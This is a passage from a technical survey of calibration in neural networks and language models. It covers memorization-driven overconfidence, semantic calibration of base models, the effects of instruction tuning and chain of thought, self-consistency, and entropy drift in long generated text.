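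With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 across a wide range of test errors. The two kinds of run began to diverge around batch 500. Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on repeated sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and final test ECE rose almost in proportion to final test error. The error gap exceeded the calibration gap throughout training for all six kinds of architecture. The same patterns appeared with all ten classes and 25,000 images.

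### How memorization produces overconfidence

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower its log loss only by becoming more confident. The loss on an image is 0.010 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps pushing confidence towards 1. Nothing limits this effect to the training images, so confidence on new images rises too.

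In the limit of infinite training time, every prediction has a confidence of 1. If such a network misclassifies 12% of new images, its accuracy is 0.88 at a confidence of 1, so its test ECE equals its test error, 0.12. Train error and train ECE are both zero, so the error gap and the calibration gap are also both 0.12. Real training stops after finite time, so test ECE usually ends a little below test error.

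In this example, a developer could use temperature scaling to lower the network's confidence from nearly 1 to about 0.88, which would bring test ECE close to zero. Train ECE would rise to about 0.12, because the network would still be right on every training image. The developer has to choose the temperature on held-out examples, because the best temperature for the training set would make the network even more confident.

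### Two conflicting studies of image classifiers

Guo and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks were badly overconfident, unlike the smaller networks of a decade earlier. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated. They attributed much of this to architecture, since the two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions.

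Carrell and colleagues reconcile the two by suggesting that the networks differed in how far they had memorized their training data. Guo and colleagues studied networks that could classify almost all of their training images correctly. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as shown by a rise in log loss on the test data. The ViT and MLP-Mixer models in the 2021 comparison, by contrast, had been pretrained on very large sets of labelled images. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the network that became so overconfident on 10,000 repeated images was also a ViT.

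However, one of Minderer and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation less well. They compared versions of a convolutional model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one model size, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Keeping the number of training steps constant made no significant difference.

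Temperature scaling removes uniform overconfidence, the main symptom of memorization, so the scaled figures are a weak test of memorization's effect. All three versions were also fine-tuned on the same 1.3 million images, which could have left them with similar error gaps regardless of their earlier training data. Even so, memorization explains the severe overconfidence found in 2017 better than the small differences among well-calibrated models.

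### Distributional generalization

A theorem gives conditions under which calibration on training data must carry over to new data. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies a property called distributional generalization. A training method has this property to within δ if the average score on every test scored between 0 and 1 differs by at most δ between training examples and new ones. For example, a test could check whether the model is wrong, or whether it is wrong with a confidence above 0.9.

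Binned ECE combines one test of this kind per bin, each comparing outcomes with forecasts. Bins of width τ give about 1/τ tests, and each test's average can change by at most δ between training data and new data. For a binary classifier, the expected difference between train ECE and test ECE is therefore at most δ/τ. With ten bins and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1.

The proof needs a strong version of the property, in which differences in opposite directions can't cancel across training runs. Kulynych and colleagues show why with an artificial training method. Half the time it produces a model with no training errors, and half the time one that gets every training example wrong. The test error is about one half either way, so the average training and test errors are about equal, even though the two differ by about one half in every run.

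The strong property holds if the dataset is large enough and training is stable enough that swapping one example hardly changes the distribution of possible trained models. Differentially private training, which adds noise to hide whether any one person's data was used, guarantees this stability, but ordinary training doesn't. The memorizing network described above has an error of 0 on training images and 0.12 on new ones, so its δ is at least 0.12. With ten bins, the limit is then above 1, so it doesn't constrain the network's calibration.

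The theorem does not prove Carrell and colleagues' second claim either, because it assumes that the model behaves similarly on every test, while their claim relies only on error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) later bounded the calibration gap by a measure of how much the model's outputs reveal about which examples it trained on.

### Pretraining on text

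Pretraining a language model resembles the runs with fresh images, since the model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, explains why a single pass should not cause overconfidence. The first time a batch of text is used, the model's weights do not yet depend on it, so the loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text, and training on it amounts to training on the test loss. This is no longer true on a second pass, because the weights already reflect the batch. The argument covers only the gap between training text and new text, so a model with too little training could still be miscalibrated on both.

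Recent measurements suggest that the next-token probabilities of pretrained models are only slightly miscalibrated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) adjusts these probabilities and measures how much the loss falls. For 26 public models with 7 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest reduction was 0.044% of the loss. A better adjustment might reduce the loss further, so this is a lower limit on the miscalibration.

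Single-pass pretraining may become less common as developers run short of new text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that a few passes over the same text lower the loss almost as well as new text does. With more passes, repetition loses its value and the loss on held-out text eventually starts to rise, according to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). These results are about loss rather than calibration, but in Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, a rising test loss indicated growing overconfidence.

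### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to the runs with repeated images, because the datasets are small and developers often make several passes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested the effect of extra passes directly. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties, making one, three or five passes over 4,000 examples in the last stage of training. They estimated the model's confidence from 16 sampled answers per question.

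They also varied the share of training examples that were one-offs, meaning no other example had the same combination of chemical elements. After one pass, ECE on new materials was about the same whatever the share of one-offs. After three or five passes, it rose with that share. One possible reason is that a model can learn a general pattern from several related examples but can only memorize an isolated one. Most of the test materials used combinations of elements absent from the training data, which makes the test harder than the one Carrell and colleagues used. The harder test does not explain the effect of repetition, since the test materials were the same after one, three and five passes.

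Figures from *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) show two language models reaching almost exactly the end state of the memorizing image classifier:

| Model | Stage of fine-tuning | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Early | 7.00% | 2.82% |
| Llama3-8B | Late | 6.60% | 6.33% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Early | 4.70% | 2.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Late | 3.30% | 3.14% |

Both models became slightly more accurate, and both ended with an ECE just below their error rate. If Llama3-8B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence at the end was about 99.7%, including on questions it got wrong.

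Calibration after fine-tuning also depends on what the model already knew. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on sets of science questions that mixed ones it could already answer with ones it could not. The more familiar questions a set contained, the worse the model's calibration was, both on similar questions and on two other tests. When the model trained only on familiar questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, whereas both rose together when it trained on unfamiliar ones.

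The mechanism is the same as in the image classifiers, since a model that already knows the answers can lower its loss only by becoming more confident. But this finding complicates the advice to avoid memorization. A model has to memorize new facts, yet they harmed calibration less than familiar ones did, perhaps because the model was still learning them. Filtering out familiar questions doesn't reliably help, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

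Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately made a model overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of its training examples. This reduced the false statements it generated by up to 40%.

Fine-tuning has a less predictable effect on discrimination. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests six models on three tasks with twelve ways of computing confidence. After fine-tuning, confidence ranked answers by quality less well in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in the other 104. The study calls this calibration, but its measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would not change if confidence rose uniformly, as in the table.

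### Other losses and new domains

Carrell and colleagues' inequality holds for any training method, but their claims apply to training with log loss. With another objective, ECE on the training data may be far from zero. For example, a reward for correctness pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1. If such answers are right 70% of the time, ECE on the training questions approaches 0.3, even without memorization. Label smoothing, by contrast, lowers the training target for the correct token to slightly below 1, so a model that fits these targets is underconfident on its training data. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, use it to offset the overconfidence they found in instruction-tuned models.

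The claims also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A model that has memorized nothing can be right on 90% of familiar questions with a confidence of 0.9, then keep that confidence in a new field where it is right 70% of the time. Its ECE there is 0.2, and comparing its calibration on training data and on similar held-out data would not have revealed the problem. When Minderer and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted their test images, both error and ECE generally rose, although more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer.

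Overconfidence from fine-tuning can also spread to new domains. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same exam in many languages. The tuned versions were worse calibrated in every language, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

A larger training set doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a model that makes decisions about text instead of generating it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.6% with a tenth of the training data and 4.1% with a fifth, but with all the data its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Calibration varied about as much between repeated runs as between dataset sizes, so the study recommends measuring it on held-out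 examples from the setting where the model will be used.

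## Calibration over the meaning of answers in pretrained models

Pretrained models have nearly calibrated next-token probabilities. They are often calibrated over the meanings of their answers too, although their training objective does not include meaning.

### Multiple-choice answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled each possible answer with a letter, asked the model for the letter of the right one, and took the probability it gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including hard logic problems and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of five solved examples to the prompt.

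Kadavath and colleagues did not expect the same result without visible options, because the model would then divide its probability among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" instead of assigning it to a single letter. Accuracy and calibration got worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

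They also tried two methods for free-form answers. In one, they showed the model an answer it had written and asked whether it was true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but adding examples improved the calibration. In the other, they sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely its answer was to be right. These predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. They were far too low when the task was to predict the last word of a passage.

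Both methods ask the model for a second judgement about its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues looked for calibration in the answers themselves.

### Semantic confidence

The analysis starts with a collapsing function B, which takes a question and a reply and assigns the reply to one of several groups. If B groups replies by meaning, the total probability of the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, c. The model counts as right on a question if this group matches the reference answer.

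B can also group replies by something other than meaning, such as language or first letter. The theory is an attempt to explain which groupings a model will be calibrated for.

Semantic calibration applies to the most common answer among many sampled replies, which is more reliable than the single reply a user normally reads. When a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions, its most common answer is right on 70% of them. A random reply gives that answer 70% of the time, so it is both the most common answer and right 49% of the time. The other 30% of replies can be right only on the remaining 30% of questions, so they add at most 9 points. One random reply is therefore right 49% to 58% of the time.

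### Why lowering log loss can calibrate meanings

Suppose a model is miscalibrated, so that on questions where its confidence is 0.7, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every reply that gives the most common answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other reply by 4/3, is a simple change that would lower its log loss. The first group of replies then has a total probability of 0.6 and the second has 0.4, while the relative probabilities of different wordings within each group stay the same.

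The loss rises by log(7/6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the top group is right, and falls by log(4/3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. The average reduction is 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model should not have such easy gains left.

The general argument uses the same kind of change, called a tilt. Multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by eᵗ, then rescale all the replies so that their probabilities add up to 1. The strength of the tilt, t = τ(c), may depend on the confidence c. Let Y be 1 if the reference answer falls in the top group and 0 if it does not. The tilt changes the log loss on a question by

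log(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − t·Y.

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the new weight on the top group. At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − Y. If the tilt has a small strength ετ(c), the derivative of the expected log loss with respect to ε, at ε = 0, is therefore

−E[τ(c) × (Y − c)].

If the model is calibrated, Y averages c among the questions with confidence c, so the derivative is zero for every function τ. If it isn't, choosing a τ that is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident makes the derivative negative, so a small enough tilt lowers the loss. Large tilts don't lower a calibrated model's loss either, because log(1 − c + c·eᵗ) is convex in t, so the expected loss is lowest where its slope is zero. A model is thus semantically calibrated exactly when no tilt lowers its expected log loss, a property called local loss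 optimality. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* had established a similar equivalence for yes-or-no predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to groups of texts.

They also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. It implies that these tilts could lower log loss by at least 0.02 nats per question when the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1, but the possible reduction may be as little as 0.0002 nats when the ECE is 0.01. Training on log loss therefore pushes much less against small calibration errors than against large ones.

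Even the forecaster who gives a 26% chance of rain every day satisfies local loss optimality, although her forecasts are of little use. But training on log loss doesn't guarantee it, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* gives a counterexample. Half of the examples belong to class 0, with a measurement x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so even the fit with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. Correcting its output would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce the corrected curve.

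A deep network is more flexible because a few extra layers can represent such a correction. A well-trained network has therefore plausibly already made the correction, though this does not prove it. The relevant loss is also the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch this loss closely and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often watch only the error rate and keep training. On this account, a simple correction could still have lowered the loss of the overconfident 2017 classifiers on new images, but not on their training images.

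### Predicting the answer before writing it

A tilt acts on whole replies, but a language model generates one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onward. Take the invented replies about the capital of France from the first section, where the Paris group has a total probability of 0.90, and suppose that answers with this confidence are right only 80% of the time. The correction is a tilt with eᵗ = 4/9. Nakkiran and colleagues show that each token's new probability is proportional to

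old probability × [1 + (eᵗ − 1) × g],

where g is the probability that a reply ends in the top group if it continues with that token. For the first token, this gives:

| First token | Old probability | g | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |
| It's | 0.25 | 1 | 0.22 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability of "The" rises slightly because one in six of the replies that begin with it ends with Lyon. After "The capital of France is", the same rule lowers the probability of Paris from 0.83 to 0.69. The total probability of Paris across all replies is then 0.80.

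The correction requires the overall confidence and a value of g for every candidate token before the model writes its first word. The model's internal computation therefore has to contain a good estimate of which answers the model is likely to give, though the model doesn't need to have the right answer. Such an estimate is plausible for a question about a capital city, but usually not for a long calculation.

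Nakkiran and colleagues therefore conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers. They prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of useful tilts, and that a small circuit can compute the tilted probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. The second result shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that training would find it. For the remaining step, they assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy to learn. In support, they cite a proof of a related result for training that finds the best network in a given family, which ordinary training may not do.

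The conjecture also has to hold for each kind of question separately. A model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, yet calibrated on a mixture of the two. To correct both errors, it would have to distinguish the two kinds of question, which is easy here but might not be for kinds that are more similar.

Researchers can check the conjecture's condition without knowing the correct answers, because they only need to measure how well a model predicts its own answers.

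### Base models on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level problems. They tested factual knowledge with TriviaQA and with SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Every prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought.

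For each question, the researchers drew 50 replies at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, using a fixed smoothing width of 0.05. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when answering without a chain of thought. Calibration was similar for phrase and sentence answers, although sentences allow many more wordings of the same answer.

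Calibration did not improve with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because developers seldom publish training details. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were mostly well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are better calibrated on multiple-choice tests, but the two results don't conflict, because a small model may have trouble with lettered options and still give sensible free-form answers. The theory doesn't directly involve model size. A small model knows fewer answers, but it can be calibrated if its replies differ from one another often enough on the questions it gets wrong.

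The measurements depend on how the replies are grouped. When models replied in sentences, another language model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each reply to a short answer. For the factual questions, it also decided which short answers meant the same thing. If it merges different answers, the measured confidence is too high, and if it separates "Seattle" from "Seattle, WA", the measured confidence is too low. The mathematics results are a partial check, because a simple program extracted and compared the final answers when models replied with short answers or chains of thought. Base models that answered briefly were also well calibrated on mathematics.

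The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text and have the answers that text would lead one to expect. TruthfulQA breaks this condition. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, a model that imitates them well will also repeat it with high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by miscalibration on free-form answers to these questions. Kadavath and colleagues got a good result on TruthfulQA by showing the model the true answer among the options.

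*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found much larger calibration errors in base models. The models had to name the purpose of a user's request, with no solved examples in the prompt. Confidence was the probability of the written reply, which, unlike confidence over meanings, counts each wording separately. Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.220 as a base model and 0.085 after instruction tuning, but tuning worsened calibration in five of the eight model pairs and improved it in three. The lack of examples may also have put base models at a disadvantage, since their training does not prepare them to answer a bare instruction in a set format.

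### Instruction tuning

The theory predicts calibration only for models trained on log loss, which include base models and models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It makes no prediction about models trained on preferences or with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. This is consistent with the theory, but so would good calibration have been.

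A comparison of three related models is more informative. They are the base model Mistral-7B and two versions of it from the Zephyr project, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The base and SFT versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was substantially miscalibrated. This is expected if the loss function matters, since DPO does not use a proper scoring rule. However, this is only one family of models, and the previous section described cases where repeated SFT alone caused overconfidence. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to "RL instruction-tuning". In the version published at a 2026 conference, they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures", which fits DPO better but also includes SFT, which did little harm in this comparison.

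*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for base models with another measure, the average probability of an answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 were all better calibrated than their tuned versions. This suggested correcting a tuned model by letting it write the answer, then using the base model's probabilities for the same tokens as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the ECE was still 0.246, down from 0.453. The semantic theory doesn't imply that this method will be calibrated, because the base model scores one wording of an answer that another model chose.

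*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, when asked for their confidence, were worse calibrated than base models with or without the special formatting used for conversations. According to the paper, the chat format itself therefore does not cause the difference.

Temperature scaling can easily undo some of the damage. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was very overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe problem. Many of the instruction-tuned models tested gave almost all their probability to one letter on nearly every question, whether the answer was right or wrong.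 Temperature scaling can't fix this because the probabilities no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought lets a model use intermediate steps to reach an answer it could not have produced directly. The model therefore often can't predict its answer from the question alone, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions directly became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

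The models became underconfident, although language models are often overconfident. This happened because a vote can be right more often than the individual chains. Suppose that on every question, 60% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the rest make assorted mistakes. The most common answer is then always right, but its share is only 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.4. A confidence of 0.6 would be correct for one randomly chosen reply, but it is too low for the result of the vote.

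Tilting this model toward its most common answer could reduce its loss by up to log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, per question, over 20 times the reduction in the earlier example. Pretraining leaves a gain of this size unrealised because, to tilt this way, the model must predict before it starts reasoning which answer its chains will reach most often.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training models to skip the reasoning. They sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles from five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style, they then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a small add-on to produce the final answers directly from the question. They scored each add-on by the KL divergence between its answer distribution and the original model's on 2,000 questions kept out of training. This measures how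 closely the two distributions match, whether or not the answers are right.

The original model was well calibrated where the add-on could predict the answers well. The poor predictions and large calibration errors came from the chain-of-thought runs and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The last case is useful evidence because the exception fits the theory but could not have been predicted from model type or answer style. But there were only 15 combinations, all from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern is the difference between answering with and without reasoning. A stronger test would compare the same base model's direct answers across many kinds of question.

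Instruction-tuned models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems, so chain of thought has no fixed effect on calibration. Whether a model is underconfident or overconfident depends on how often its chains are right and whether the wrong ones reach the same answer. Suppose 30% of a model's chains reach the right answer. If the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.3. If they all reach the same wrong answer, the most common answer is wrong and has a confidence of 0.7.

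### Agreement among models that reason

Müller and colleagues tested, among other things, whether semantic calibration persists when models reason at length. They collected 685,000 replies from up to 20 models on seven sets of mostly scientific questions. For long answers, they tested only instruction-tuned and reasoning models, for which the theory makes no predictions. The share of replies that agreed on the final answer was well calibrated across model families and datasets, but stated confidence and measures based on token probabilities were not.

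This result shows that neither instruction tuning nor reasoning has to destroy semantic calibration. It seems to conflict with the miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in such models, but the two studies measured slightly different things. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. A model that rejected every option would be right on 75% of these judgements, so a high rate of agreement carries less risk of overconfidence there than in an open-ended answer. They reported reliability diagrams and ECE, but they also summarized calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model that was underconfident by 20 points at every level.

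Müller and colleagues list three conditions under which agreement can mislead: the model repeats the same mistake, the question has more than one reasonable reading, or the replies are grouped incorrectly. They found no sign that any of these was a systematic problem in their data. Other studies from 2026 found that repeated mistakes were common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Müller and colleagues also used. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

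Small models did no better in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which also used hard science questions. In the group of questions where a model's replies agreed most, a Qwen model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and a Llama model's only 28.6%. The Llama model was more accurate on the questions where its replies agreed least. Ordinary overconfidence can't explain that reversal, and the study leaves the cause open.

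*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points to reasoning as one source of agreement on wrong answers. The study switched reasoning on and off in the same model, at two sizes, and kept the prompt, sampling settings and grading the same, whereas most comparisons use reasoning and non-reasoning models that were also trained differently. Over five benchmarks and 74,944 samples, the wrong answers were more concentrated when the model reasoned. The study also tried seven ways of giving more confident replies extra weight in the vote, but none reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

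Agreement still carries some information about a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the two rose together across 36 combinations of models and datasets. A 70% share can often be read as a 70% chance of being right when a base model answers familiar questions directly, but for a reasoning model this has to be checked on questions with known answers, preferably ones as hard as those the model will face.

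## How calibration changes as a generated text grows longer

The trivia answers in the previous section are only a few tokens long. A story or a program runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model predicts each one from everything it has already written. For texts this long, the property to check is entropy calibration, from the first section. If p̂ is the probability that the model gives to a text, the condition is

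average of −log p̂ over texts the model writes = average of −log p̂ over texts people write.

The left side is the model's entropy, and the right side is its log loss. Comparing them token by token also shows whether the gap between them grows as the text gets longer.

Cao and colleagues derive this condition from ordinary calibration by scoring predictions with log loss instead of as right or wrong, then averaging over all prompts. The averaging makes the condition weak, much like comparing mean confidence with overall accuracy. A model with too much entropy in stories and too little in recipes could satisfy it.

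### Entropy that rises with length

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced the condition and found that leading models of the time failed it. They reported both averages as perplexities:

| Model | Training text | Perplexity of human text | Perplexity of the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
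| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the difference is 0.95 nats per token. The entropy matched the log loss at the first word and then rose quickly.

The usual explanation is that the model predicts each token from human-written text during training but from its own text during generation, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. If the model picks an odd word, the context becomes less like those in training, so its next probabilities are less reliable and another odd word becomes more likely.

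A simple calculation shows how much damage small errors could do. Suppose the model's next-token distribution has an average KL divergence of ε from the true one. Log probabilities add up, so the divergence over t tokens is εt. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts a divergence D into a limit of √(D/2) on how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. The limit therefore grows with the square root of the length. In the short form that Cao and colleagues give, the entropy at token t can differ from the log loss by as much as

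ε + √(εt).

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.33 nats at token 10 and 3.17 nats at token 1,000. An extra 3.17 nats would multiply the perplexity by about 24.

The short form omits some factors, so it gives the growth rate of the possible error but not its size. Braverman and colleagues proved that the average gap over T tokens is at most √(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T), where M is the vocabulary size. For 1,000 tokens, ε = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is 48 nats. A token's entropy can't exceed log M, which is 10.8 nats here, so the exact bound gives no useful limit at this length.

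Braverman and colleagues also give an example in which the error is that severe. A model writes exactly as people do, except that before each token it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random tokens. Suppose T is 1,000 and human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token. The model then switches in 63% of its texts, and 37% of all its tokens are random. Its entropy averages about 5.9 nats per token. Its log loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per token higher than a perfect model's, because it assigns only a thousandth of its probability to switching at each step. A developer who watched only the log loss would probably not notice the flaw.

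### Rare tokens and the amount of training data

More training data lowers ε, but it may not make long texts much more stable. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately crude model. Its training data are m tokens drawn from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model counts the tokens and then writes by drawing from those it has seen. Once it produces a token that it saw only once in training, it draws from a distribution with higher entropy from then on.

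Let q be the chance of derailing at each token, and C the entropy that derailing adds. As long as qt is small, the expected entropy at token t is about qtC above its starting value. With q = 0.0001 and C = 5 nats, the excess is 0.05 nats at token 100 and about 0.5 at token 1,000. The total excess over a text grows with the square of its length.

The chance q equals the share of the training data made up of tokens that occur exactly once. These are mostly tokens with a probability near 1/m. In a power law, such tokens have ranks around m^(1/α), so there are roughly m^(1/α) of them. Their share of the m training tokens therefore falls as

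m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1).

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and a thousandfold increase in data reduces the chance of derailing tenfold. If α is about 1.1, the exponent is −0.10, and the same tenfold reduction requires 10¹⁰ times as much data. Word frequencies in human text typically have an α close to 1. With such a heavy tail, a larger dataset always contains more items that occur only once.

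Real language models don't store word counts, and few tokens in their vocabularies occur just once in training. Cao and colleagues suppose, without testing it directly, that the ideas and phenomena in text have a similarly heavy tail, so that some appear only once even in the largest models' training data.

### Measurements on 19 models

They tested whether larger models drift less, using 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories from an online forum and solutions to programming problems. Each model started from 128 tokens of human text and wrote up to 1,024 more, for 5,000 examples per dataset. The calibration error was the difference between the average entropy per token of the models' continuations and the log loss on the human-written continuations.

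On human text, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. For the two kinds of prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while for code it rose more slowly in larger models.

Cao and colleagues summarized the effect of size with an exponent, which they found by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of error and model size. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference. The predictions come from the crude model, using the value of α that Cao and colleagues measured in each dataset.

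| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent is about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. The newer families improve somewhat more with size. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so an exponent of −0.13 would roughly halve the error on prose, and −0.35 would cut the error on code to about a sixth. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models benefited from a late stage of pretraining on better and less varied text, but most developers have not published enough detail to check this.

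The agreement with the theory is suggestive, but it rests on only three datasets. The theory also concerns the amount of data, while the measurements compare parameter counts, so the comparison assumes that developers increased both together. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is impossible when α is below 1 because the probabilities would not add up to a finite total. The positive prediction for Wikipedia therefore does not mean that more data would make things worse.

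In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, passages with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token were fluent. Those above about 5 were incoherent, and one at 7.6 was a string of random characters. Passages below 1 were repetitive lists or copies of training text, such as a numbered series of tropical storms. Passages with too much or too little entropy also scored lower in an automatic comparison with human writing.

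### Why the usual remedies raise log loss

Chatbots' long texts stay coherent partly because developers rarely sample from a model's full distribution. Nucleus sampling drops the least likely tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p sampling keeps those whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing them.

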